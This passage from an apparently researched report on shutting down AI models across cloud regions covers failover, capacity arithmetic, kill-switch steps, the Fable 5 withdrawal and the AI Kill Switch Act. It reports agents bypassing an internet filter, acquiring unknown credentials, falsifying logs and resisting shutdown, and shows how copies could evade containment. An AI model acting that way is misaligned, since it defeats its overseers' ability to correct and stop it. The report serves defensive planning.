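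Operators who plan a cut can prevent this by turning off the suspect workload's failover, automatic scaling and scheduled restarts beforehand, pausing the replication of its files and logs, and revoking its credentials in every region. The developer or customer controls most of these settings, so failover may remain on if a government orders only the cloud provider to cut the network.

AWS's engineers used a switch of this kind during the October outage. Health checks were wrongly reporting working machines as faulty, so automatic failover kept removing them from service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off that failover for one type of load balancer, a program that spreads traffic over many machines. Connections recovered, and they turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. But they had taken more than two and a half hours to make that decision after their monitoring detected the problem. Responders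 who wait until they have cut a region to look for the right switch may be too late to keep work in it.

They may also be unable to use the switch. The loss of two UAE zones disrupted AWS's management console and command-line tools there, and the October outage blocked some sign-ins far from Virginia. Any failover changes should therefore be made before the cut, and responders should confirm that the changes have taken effect.

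Operators should disable failover only for the workload they want to stop, if they can identify it. Turning it off for every customer in the region would be much more harmful, because a hospital's booking system or a bank's app may be in the same buildings as the agents, and the best outcome for those services is a quick move to another region. If operators can't identify the suspect workload, they have to choose between letting it move with everyone else's and cutting other customers off from their backups.

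Public announcements can also prompt customers to move work. In March 2026, AWS's repeated advice to migrate helped customers because the danger came from drones. In a containment operation, whoever controls the suspect program would see the same notice and know to restart it elsewhere. The provider can partly prevent this by suspending that customer's account before posting anything.

Isolating a region one zone at a time has a similar drawback, because software and people can use the time between cuts to move services to the remaining zones. In the UAE, AWS lost its second zone about 17 hours after the first, and it had moved most of its services to the remaining zones within three hours of the first strike. Cutting every zone at once is therefore better.

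## Calculating what isolating one region would achieve

Failover settings determine how quickly work leaves an isolated region, but how much of it can continue depends on the capacity of the other regions. Responders can estimate that amount with simple arithmetic before they isolate a region, though they will rarely know the inputs exactly. Every number below is an illustrative assumption unless a source is given.

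### What to list for each aim

Which copies to list depends on the aim. If the aim is to stop attacks from one region, the relevant copies are those that the agents' programs there can call. If it is to keep a file inside the region, they are the complete copies of the file and any still in transit. Stopping a model altogether requires a list of every runnable or stored copy.

Each entry needs the region, someone who can stop the copies there, and the share of the model's total capacity that those copies provide. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also suggests asking how to contact the party that controls a shutdown and how to verify that the measure worked. An entry that lists only "AWS, Ohio" is less useful than one that also gives a telephone number and a way to test whether the model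 has stopped answering.

Responders should also record whether each number comes from a log, a provider's statement or a guess. For a guess, they can do the calculation with both a low and a high value. If both values lead to the same conclusion, they don't need a better figure.

### How much demand the other regions can serve

Let s be the isolated region's share of the model's total capacity, and let u be the share of total capacity in use just before the cut. If total capacity is 1, demand is u and the capacity left after the cut is 1 − s. The remaining regions serve all the demand if it fits, and otherwise as much as they have room for. Dividing what they serve by the demand gives:

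share of demand still served = the smaller of 1 and (1 − s) ÷ u

Suppose a region holds a quarter of the capacity, so s = 0.25. If the fleet is 70% busy, the result is 0.75 ÷ 0.7, which is more than 1, so the other regions can serve all demand. If the fleet is 90% busy, they can serve about 83% of it (0.75 ÷ 0.9). The table shows the share of demand still served for other values.

| Share of capacity in the isolated region | Fleet 50% busy | 70% busy | 90% busy | 100% busy |
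|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 56% | 50% |

The other regions can serve all the demand as long as s is no larger than 1 − u, the idle part of the fleet. Spare capacity therefore makes isolation less effective. Operators buy it so that customers won't notice when a region is lost, and it works equally well whether the cause is a fire or a government order.

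Uber provides a measured example from outside AI. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ride-hailing company used to run two regions that could each carry all of its traffic. With s = 0.5 and u = 0.5 at the busiest hour, Uber could lose either region and still serve everyone. It has since cut its total capacity from 2 times its peak needs to 1.3 times, so the formula now gives 65% of demand served if a region is lost at peak. Uber makes up the difference by shutting down less important programs, taking over machines that normally run batch jobs and renting more from cloud companies. Its most important services continue without interruption, while some internal tools may be down for up to an hour. The formula gives only the overall share of work that can continue, and the operator decides whose work stops.

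A result of 100% is good if responders are isolating a region to stop an attack, because other customers can keep working, but if they want to stop the model, it means that isolating the region has achieved nothing.

### Estimating the two numbers

The number of accelerators in each region isn't public, so outsiders can't look up s. *Beyond Energy* (2026), a study of how to route language-model requests between regions, therefore used randomly generated regional shares and assumed that total capacity was 1.25 times demand, which makes u 0.8. Real shares may be very unequal. *WANSpec* (2026), a paper on spreading language-model work over long distances, reports that the newest GPUs typically become available in only a few cloud regions. A model that needs those chips could have half its capacity in one region, even if its provider has dozens.

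Estimates of u vary widely with the model and the operator:

- Rarely used models leave many chips idle. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied such models at the Chinese company Ant Group. On 1,100 accelerators, they estimate that other work could have used about 38% of the time, though they call this an idealized upper bound. About 3,000 more accelerators had no real traffic at all, because Ant keeps some models ready for later tests or in case it needs to return to an old version.
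- An operator that buys enough machines for each region's own peak has spare capacity at all hours. By Xia and colleagues' figures, it would be only about 60% busy even at the busiest moment, and could lose a region with 40% of its capacity without turning anyone away.
- The most popular models may have almost nothing to spare. Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft in October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Nick Patience, a technology analyst, cites a survey from November in which 62% of companies using Claude had work slowed or blocked by usage limits within the previous 30 days. Some of those limits come from the customer's price plan and can apply when machines are idle, so the survey is weak evidence that u is close to 1.

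The effect of isolating a region also depends on the time and day. On the platform studied in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. If a region holds 20% of a model's capacity and the fleet is 95% busy on a Tuesday evening, the other regions can serve 84% of demand after the region is isolated. If the fleet is 60% busy on Sunday night, they can serve all of it.

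### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that customers can move freely to any remaining capacity. Some can't because their only address is in the isolated region, the law keeps their data in one country, or they have an account with only one cloud. Applying the formula separately to each group that shares a pool of capacity, then adding the results, is therefore more accurate.

A fleet can also be too slow well before all its chips are busy. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), which describes a tool for planning such fleets, includes a case where a fleet at only 30% utilization misses its target for response times. For ordinary customers, u should therefore be the current load divided by the highest load at which answers are still fast enough. If a fleet is 45% busy and becomes too slow above 60%, u is 0.75. An attacker's agent may tolerate slow answers, so 0.45 is a safer value of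 u for that agent. Isolation may therefore make the service unusable for customers but leave enough capacity for the attacker.

Capacity can also grow after responders isolate a region. An operator can take accelerators from other models and use them to run more copies. Shi and colleagues built software that can wake a sleeping model in about four seconds if its weights are in the server's main memory, whereas starting from nothing takes more than four minutes. Responders should therefore count the accelerators the operator could give to the model as well as those already running it. Renting more from outside takes longer. Bansal and colleagues found that no large cloud company could guarantee Uber several hundred thousand extra processor cores within minutes, and a request for a higher limit often takes days.

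### The chance of cutting every copy

Stopping a model altogether requires a different calculation, because the attempt fails if even one runnable copy remains. Whoever controls that copy can keep dozens of agents running on it and copy its weights to other machines.

If responders have to cut off n sites, and each attempt works with probability p regardless of the others, they cut off all the sites with probability pⁿ. With 20 sites and a 95% chance at each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 99% chance at each, it is about 82%. To have a 95% chance of cutting off all 20, they would need a 99.74% chance at each.

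Even 95% may be optimistic for a single site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, examines several ways US authorities might be able to stop an escaped AI system. Forcing a site off the network means reaching many private companies, including internet carriers and the building's operator, and the site remains connected if the authorities miss one path.

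The calculation also assumes that the list of copies is complete. If there is a 10% chance that an unlisted copy exists, the 82% falls to 74%.

#### Why the cuts aren't independent

The multiplication assumes that the cuts are independent, but real cuts depend on some of the same people, networks and software. Suppose the 20 sites belong to three cloud companies, and each company has a 95% chance of cutting all its sites and otherwise cuts none. The chance of cutting everything is then 0.95³, or about 86%, although each site still has a 95% chance of being cut. When cuts tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying the chances for individual sites underestimates the chance of cutting them all.

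Because of such links, a company whose control system fails may leave ten sites running rather than one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI systems could cause a catastrophe, that seemingly separate safeguards may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions.

Isolating one site can also make it harder to isolate the others. If an agent or its operator notices that the first site has gone offline, they can start moving work out of the rest. Multiplying the sites' individual chances of being isolated then overstates the chance of stopping the model. In the worst case, exactly one of the 20 sites escapes every time. If each site is equally likely to be the one that escapes, each still has a 95% chance of being offline, but the responders never stop the model.

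Colgan and colleagues add that an AI system working against a shutdown would try to cause the failures, for example by deceiving the people in charge or interfering with the computers that carry out the order. This lowers the chance of a successful shutdown at each site, so responders who estimate that chance from drills will be too confident. The simple calculation is probably too pessimistic for a model that doesn't resist and too optimistic for one that does.

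### When other parts depend on the isolated region

The capacity formula measures how much computing a region provides, which can differ greatly from how much other regions rely on it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that when several instances of an AI system run at once and feed their results into other programs, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or someone can stop them too.

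Suppose 500 agents in ten regions all get their tasks from one queue in Ohio, and Ohio runs no copies of the model. Ohio's share of capacity is 0, so by the formula, isolating it would have no effect. But the agents would finish their current tasks and run out of work. By contrast, isolating a region with a quarter of the capacity might only slow them down.

Isolating the queue's region stops agents elsewhere only while they depend on that queue. If the queue has a replica in another region and the agents' programs switch to it, the agents will be working again within minutes. Agents may also hold enough tasks to continue for days without the queue. Responders should therefore work out what each remaining part would do an hour and a day after the cut. Developers can test this in advance by blocking the connection to one region and watching what stops.

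Sienicki and Sienicki argue from logic and offer no data on how often AI systems depend on one instance. The designs described earlier suggest that such dependence is uncommon for the model itself, since providers run interchangeable copies. It is more likely for task queues, logs and credentials, which developers often keep in one place. Responders who can find these parts may achieve more by cutting them off than by isolating the region with the most accelerators.

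The argument also doesn't show that stopping one instance is useless. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off the original system may still help, and that running in many places doesn't by itself make a system uncontrollable. Their condition applies to ending the whole activity. An attack by 500 agents does less damage if 100 of them stop, even if the other 400 don't depend on them.

### Four worked cases

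The table shows whether isolating one region works in four situations. "Works" in the second column means the attack stops for as long as nobody restarts the agent elsewhere.

| Situation | Stopping attacks from the region | Keeping a file in | Stopping the model altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run whose newest checkpoint is in one region | Works | Works if nobody has already copied the checkpoint | Works for the newest version, except inside the region |
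| Unreleased model in three regions of one provider | Works | Fails for the weights | Fails, but cutting all three is realistic |
| Commercial model in 20 regions on three clouds | Works | Fails for the weights, may work for a customer's own data | Fails |
| Open-weight model | Works | Fails for the published weights, may work for a private version | Fails, and nobody can list all the copies |

#### A training run in one region

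Suppose a developer trains a model in one region and saves a checkpoint there every hour. It copies a checkpoint to a second region once a week and last did so five days ago. The training region has every copy of the newest version, so s = 1, the formula gives 0, and nobody outside the region can use that version after the cut. The developer controls the run, and the owner of the site can switch off its machines.

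Isolation works best here, with two reservations. Training may continue inside the region and keep changing the model until someone stops the machines. Anyone with access to the second region can also run the five-day-old version or resume training from it. With the same number of chips, they would need five days to catch up, and with a quarter as many, at least 20. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites can do it. The older version would therefore be fairly easy to use but difficult to update. If its developers consider it just as dangerous as the new one, isolating the training region won't be enough.

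#### An unreleased model in three regions

Suppose a developer's staff use a new model in three regions, which hold 50%, 30% and 20% of its capacity, and demand is 60% of the total. Isolating the largest region leaves enough capacity to serve 83% of demand, and isolating either of the others leaves enough to serve all of it. All three regions have the weights, so isolating one can't stop the weights from getting out through the others. It might still contain any files an agent has collected in that region.

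Cutting off all three regions has a good chance of stopping the model. If each cut has a 95% chance of working, all three work 86% of the time, and at 99% each, they all work 97% of the time. One provider runs all the regions and one developer has the list of copies, so responders need to contact only two organizations. No outside customers depend on the model, which makes the decision to cut it off easier. Other organizations may also have received the weights for testing, and responders would have to add those copies to the list.

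#### A commercial model on three clouds

Suppose 20 regions each hold 5% of a model's capacity, with ten regions on one cloud, six on another and four on the last. On each cloud, 90% of that capacity is in use. If customers could move freely between clouds, isolating one region would leave 95% of the original capacity to serve a load of 90%, and nobody would lose service.

Most customers can't switch clouds within minutes, so the calculation has to treat each cloud separately. On the cloud with four regions, each region holds a quarter of the capacity. Isolating one leaves that cloud able to serve 83% of its demand. The other clouds are unaffected, so 96.7% of overall demand is still served. Isolating one region of the cloud with ten regions leaves all demand served, because the other nine can take the full load. Isolating two regions with the same number of chips can therefore have different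 effects.

The cut does not come close to stopping the model in either case. Even an attempt to cut all 20 regions has a 36% chance of success if each cut has a 95% chance of working, and it requires action from three cloud companies. Isolating one region is useful only against something specific to it, such as an agent whose tools run there or a customer's fine-tuned version that exists nowhere else.

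#### An open-weight model

For an open-weight model, s cannot be estimated reliably because nobody can count the copies outside the large clouds. The chance of stopping every copy is practically zero. If 1,000 organizations had the weights and responders had a 99% chance of stopping each one, they would stop them all about once in 23,000 attempts. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutdown is relatively straightforward for AI systems confined to data centers, but it is unclear whether it is even technically possible for a system that has spread to personal computers.

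Isolating the region where an attacker's tools run also stops an attack by an open-weight model. But the attacker can restart with a private copy, and no provider can respond by closing an account. If someone has trained a private version further for hacking, and the only copy of the new weights is in the region, isolation may also keep that version from leaving.

### What isolation still achieves when copies remain

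Isolating a region can be worthwhile even if the model continues to run elsewhere. It has four main benefits:

- It interrupts the agents working there. The interruption may be permanent for an agent whose log and credentials have no copy elsewhere.
- It can preserve evidence. Cutting the power erases the contents of memory, which may include an agent's instructions, stolen passwords and unfinished work. Isolation leaves the machines running, so investigators can copy this material if someone inside the region gives them access. They should do it quickly, because programs overwrite memory and an agent that is still running may delete its files. They should also compare the region's logs with any that were stored outside it before the cut. In a scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, a rogue agent gives its operator falsified logs for weeks.
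- It removes capacity for large jobs. Other regions can easily absorb ordinary requests, but training a large model requires thousands of accelerators close together. If only two regions have enough free chips for such a job, isolating one halves the options, even though the formula may show that no ordinary demand is lost. Replacements are expensive and hard to find. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.
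- It gains time. A developer can use the pause to revoke an agent's credentials, warn the companies under attack and look for copies in other regions. The pause may last less than ten minutes if automatic failover is on, or days if somebody has to rebuild the agent by hand.

The time gained is valuable only if responders remove the threat before they reconnect the region. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from neutralization, which eliminates its cause. He accepts that a dangerous system may survive while contained, but warns that lifting containment too early brings back the original danger. A system that works against its overseers may also have left dormant copies on other devices, which could restart when restrictions end. Responders should therefore decide before isolating the region what they need to find, delete or revoke, and who will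 confirm that this has been done.

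## Stopping a model in every region at once

Isolating 20 regions one by one would probably miss at least one copy of a model, and it would cut off every hospital and bank that uses those regions. A developer or cloud provider can instead withdraw the model, which means stopping it wherever it runs while other services continue. This requires sending several commands to different systems, and each command misses some copies.

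### The steps of a withdrawal

The table gives a sensible order of steps for a developer that decides to stop a model running in 20 regions on three clouds. The times are rough estimates for staff who have the right permissions and have practiced the steps.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze replication and automatic failover | Whoever owns the storage and serving settings | Minutes | Copies that already exist elsewhere |
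| Disable the model in request routing | The developer on its own service, each cloud provider on its platform | Seconds to minutes | Calls that bypass the router, answers already in progress |
| Revoke service credentials | The account's administrators | Minutes, or hours for sessions already open | Credentials nobody knows about |
| Stop the serving jobs | Whoever runs the machines | Minutes | Research copies and jobs missing from the inventory |
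| Withdraw the keys to the stored weights | The owner of each key | Minutes per key | Copies in memory, unencrypted files, copies under other keys |
| Notify the other providers | The developer | Minutes to hours | Holders missing from the list |
| Verify | The developer, the providers, outside auditors | Hours to days | Stored copies that nobody is running |

The freeze comes first because serving software treats a deliberate stop as a failure. A controller program typically keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that stop. If an engineer stops 50 jobs in Oregon but leaves the target at 50, the controller starts 50 more. Engineers therefore have to set the target to zero in every region. With replication paused, they also have to delete any unwanted files in each region separately.

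Disabling the model in routing has the quickest visible effect, because new requests fail almost at once. But many programs switch to a second model when requests to the first fail, so an agent that is attacking other companies might continue with that one. If the agent is the danger, responders also have to suspend its account.

The next step involves the credentials that customers use to call the model and those that serving jobs use to fetch weights and keys. Many are temporary. On AWS, a session under a role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the administrator allows it. Preventing new sessions doesn't end those already open, so the administrator also has to add a rule that denies requests from sessions begun before a given time. According to Colgan and colleagues, agents in tests have acquired and used credentials their operators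 didn't know about. An administrator working from a list of known credentials would miss these.

Stopping the serving jobs clears the weights from the accelerators, but developers need a list of those jobs and may not have one for experimental copies. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive in November 2023, imagined an engineer trying to stop GPT-4. The engineer would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several APIs, ask Microsoft to turn off its own, and find any uncatalogued copies in both companies' experimental services. OpenAI's models now run on more clouds than they did then.

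#### Why withdrawing a key doesn't stop a running copy

Developers usually store weights encrypted. When a serving job starts, it must get permission from a key service to decrypt the files. It then loads the weights into accelerator memory, after which it no longer needs the key. If an operator withdraws the key at 14:00, a copy that started at 13:55 may keep running until somebody stops it or its machine restarts. AWS warns of a similar delay with encrypted disks, which stay readable to a running server after the customer disables the key. Withdrawing the key therefore prevents new copies from starting but does little to existing ones, so this step comes after stopping the jobs.

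AWS also lets customers replicate a key to several regions, so a file copied from Virginia to Ohio can be decrypted in Ohio. Customers can turn each replica on or off separately, so disabling the key in Virginia leaves the one in Ohio working, and somebody has to check every region's replica. The other cloud companies encrypt their copies with their own keys.

Operators can re-enable a disabled key, but deleting it destroys the weights if no other key or unencrypted copy exists, and investigators may need those weights. Partly for this reason, AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. Operators should also check what else the key protects, because other models may depend on it.

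#### Checking that the model has stopped

The developer should contact the other providers while its own staff are working on the first step, since it can't control how long the providers take to respond. It can then check the providers' work by sending test requests to every address in every region. A failed request shows that customers have lost access, but not that the weights have been removed from the machines. To check that, the provider has to look at its list of running jobs and how busy the accelerators are.

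Checking once that a model is off isn't enough, because a test team can restart it by accident if its files and permissions are still in place. Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then accidentally put it back online about a week later during testing.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers worldwide. It had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, three days earlier. Fable 5 was built on the other, Claude Mythos 5, which has strong hacking skills and was available to fewer customers.

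According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to look for software vulnerabilities, and the US government reviewed their report. The Commerce Department responded with an export control directive that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

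Anthropic complied but called the finding narrow. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to pull the model.

The outage-tracking site IsDown kept copies of the notices in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) includes a third notice, from Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models. The table converts the times to Eastern time, assuming IsDown's are in UTC.

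| Event | Eastern time | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the directive | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | |
| Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | June 12, 8:50 p.m. | 3.5 hours |
| AWS posts a notice for Bedrock | June 12, 9:26 p.m. | 4.1 hours |
| Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | June 13, 4:25 a.m. | 11.1 hours |

These are the times of the announcements, and access may have ended earlier. The withdrawal took hours at most on the largest platforms. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and that all other models still worked. The request confirms that a developer depends on the provider to stop copies on Bedrock. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also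 lost the model, and that running sessions began to fail.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, about 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the model returned to the company's own products on July 1. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft customers regained it soon afterwards. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The model's quick return shows that the weights had stayed in storage throughout.

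Conditions were unusually favorable. Anthropic cooperated, the model wasn't resisting, its weights weren't public, and it had been on sale for only three days, which left customers little time to build private deployments around it. The notices don't show when the last copy left accelerator memory. Still, the case shows that several companies can stop serving one model worldwide in an evening without isolating any region.

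The directive was poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model because it restricted who could use Fable 5. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the model could have kept answering Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the government's use of export controls.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

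OpenAI later stopped some of its own work by type of activity. On September 20, 2026, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

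A rule of this kind applies in every region, and it can cover internal work that suspending customers' access would not. But only OpenAI could see whether every team had complied. Pausing use of a model also leaves its weights and checkpoints where they were.

### Why engineers avoid global switches

A command that can stop a model everywhere can also break a service everywhere. Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, began with one change to data shared by all its regions, according to Google's incident report.

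The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's quota. On May 29, engineers began releasing a new quota check region by region, as usual. The new code contained a mistake, but that code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added such a policy with some fields left blank. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, so requests failed worldwide.

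Engineers traced the outage to a global change within 10 minutes. They had already built an off switch for the new check, and they finished turning the check off in every region 40 minutes after the outage began. Most regions then recovered, but Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database.

Engineers try to avoid such failures through staged rollout, changing one region and watching for problems before moving on to more. In an emergency, this keeps the model running longer. Suppose an operator withdraws a model from 20 regions in groups of 1, 3, 6 and 10, an hour apart. After the operator begins, the last ten regions keep serving the model for three hours, and the 20 regions together serve it for 45 region-hours. An agent whose calls fail in the first region has three hours to find another that still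 works.

The operator can limit the risk by using a command that can disable only one named model, so it can't take down a company's storage or its other models. Engineers can test the command regularly on an old model that few people use. They can also send it separately to each region's system, so that an error in one region doesn't stop it from working in the others.

It is harder to decide what should happen when the switch itself fails. After the outage, Google promised that Service Control would "fail open", letting requests through if a check broke. That protects customers, but if a block on a dangerous model relied on such a check, the block would fail too. The alternative is to make each copy of the model stop unless it can regularly confirm that it still has permission to run. Copies in an isolated region would then shut themselves down, but any fault in the permission system would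 shut down the model for everyone, much as the blank fields caused the 2025 outage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law specifically requires developers to be able to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

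The sponsors' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company must be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

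The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes interference with a shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, and loss of control, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The company would have to do the following as soon as practicable:

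- preserve the model's weights and operating records;
- notify users and operators where it can;
- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, which officials would then verify through audits or inspections.

It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. According to Anadolu Agency, the government wouldn't get its own switch or direct access to the companies' servers.

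The operator must preserve the weights, and deleting the only key would violate the order, so disabling it is the right step. But somebody could run a preserved copy again, and the bill has no rules on where to keep it or how many copies may remain.

Under the bill, orders go to the company that operates the model, which need not be its developer. AWS operates the copies of Claude on Bedrock, so it could receive an order directly if it earned at least $500 million a year from that model. If a cloud earned less, officials would have to order the developer to act, and the developer would have to ask the cloud to do so. A company that only rents out machines doesn't offer the model to anyone, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it.

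The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. The maximum would exceed the daily revenue from any model that earns less than $7.3 billion a year, but a company whose model earns more might find it cheaper to pay.

The bill also doesn't cover some situations that alarm its supporters. It applies only to incidents outside structured testing, and it exempts companies that don't offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Officials might therefore have had no power to issue an order over the incident that prompted the bill.

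*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes kill-switch proposals for leaving it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill names an official and lists the incidents that would justify a shutdown. It is vaguer about what to shut off, since "shut down" could mean closing the public service or removing every runnable copy, including those on other companies' machines.

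#### Status and related bills

As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that President Trump dislikes measures that could slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches, but no certain timetable (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

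Several other bills overlap with this one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for controlling AI agents. Senators blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a separate House bill with the same name eight days later. The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill on advanced AI oversight, would, as first written, stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that protect people more. Lieu also opposes a federal law that prevents states from going further.

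### If the developer can't or won't stop the model

The bill relies on a company being able to carry out an order. Colgan and colleagues consider what happens if it can't, and list six measures in order from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
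| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force the site off the network | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are weak or untested |
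| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Isolating a region belongs on the second rung of the ladder if the cloud provider agrees to it and on the fifth if the authorities have to force it. Most steps for withdrawing a model belong on the second and third rungs. They come before forced isolation because they disturb fewer bystanders, and they can also reach more copies.

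The third rung worked in the Fable 5 case because the other companies running the model complied. Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which it would fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model's weights, trains the model further for hacking and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The license limits what the firm may sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware. The agent also creates its own credentials under the firm's account, so revoking the credentials on record doesn't stop it.

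If the companies involved refuse to act, forcing a shutdown would be slow. The realistic way is through the courts, and neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly. Even if the power were cut, the data centers might keep running, as some did on backup generators or batteries in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper covers only US authorities and does not consider controls on the model itself, such as withdrawing keys.

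*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as straightforward in data centers, but it mostly addresses whether engineers know how to switch off machines they have found. The findings above mostly concern whether officials can get someone to do so quickly, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. *Technical Requirements* also finds no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting computing at the level of a data center, although it considers controls built into chips or software much less ready.

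The 2025 paper also warns that finding the machines could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Its last resorts for AI systems that have spread to personal computers include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. That might work better on home computers, which rarely have backup generators, than on data centers, but it would also cut power to everyone else in the area.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports the 2025 paper's claim about cooperative companies with known copies. But in the Brown scenario, the firm runs its agent entirely in a data center, and the developer still can't stop it. So how straightforward a shutdown is depends at least as much on who controls the machines as on whether they are in data centers.

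Rehearsing the broader shutdowns would help. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast that 60% would say so.

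## Keeping fewer copies that can run

Practice makes each step of a shutdown more likely to work. A developer can also limit in advance how many runnable copies a model has and which regions may hold them, so that the steps have to work in fewer places. If a model ran in only one region, isolating that region would cut off access for everyone outside it. But operators have good reasons to make copies, and a limit has to allow for them.

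### Where the advice comes from

The US research organization RAND (2024) gave an early version of this advice in a report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels by the attacks a system could withstand, from those by amateurs (level 1) to most top-priority operations by the most capable states (level 5).

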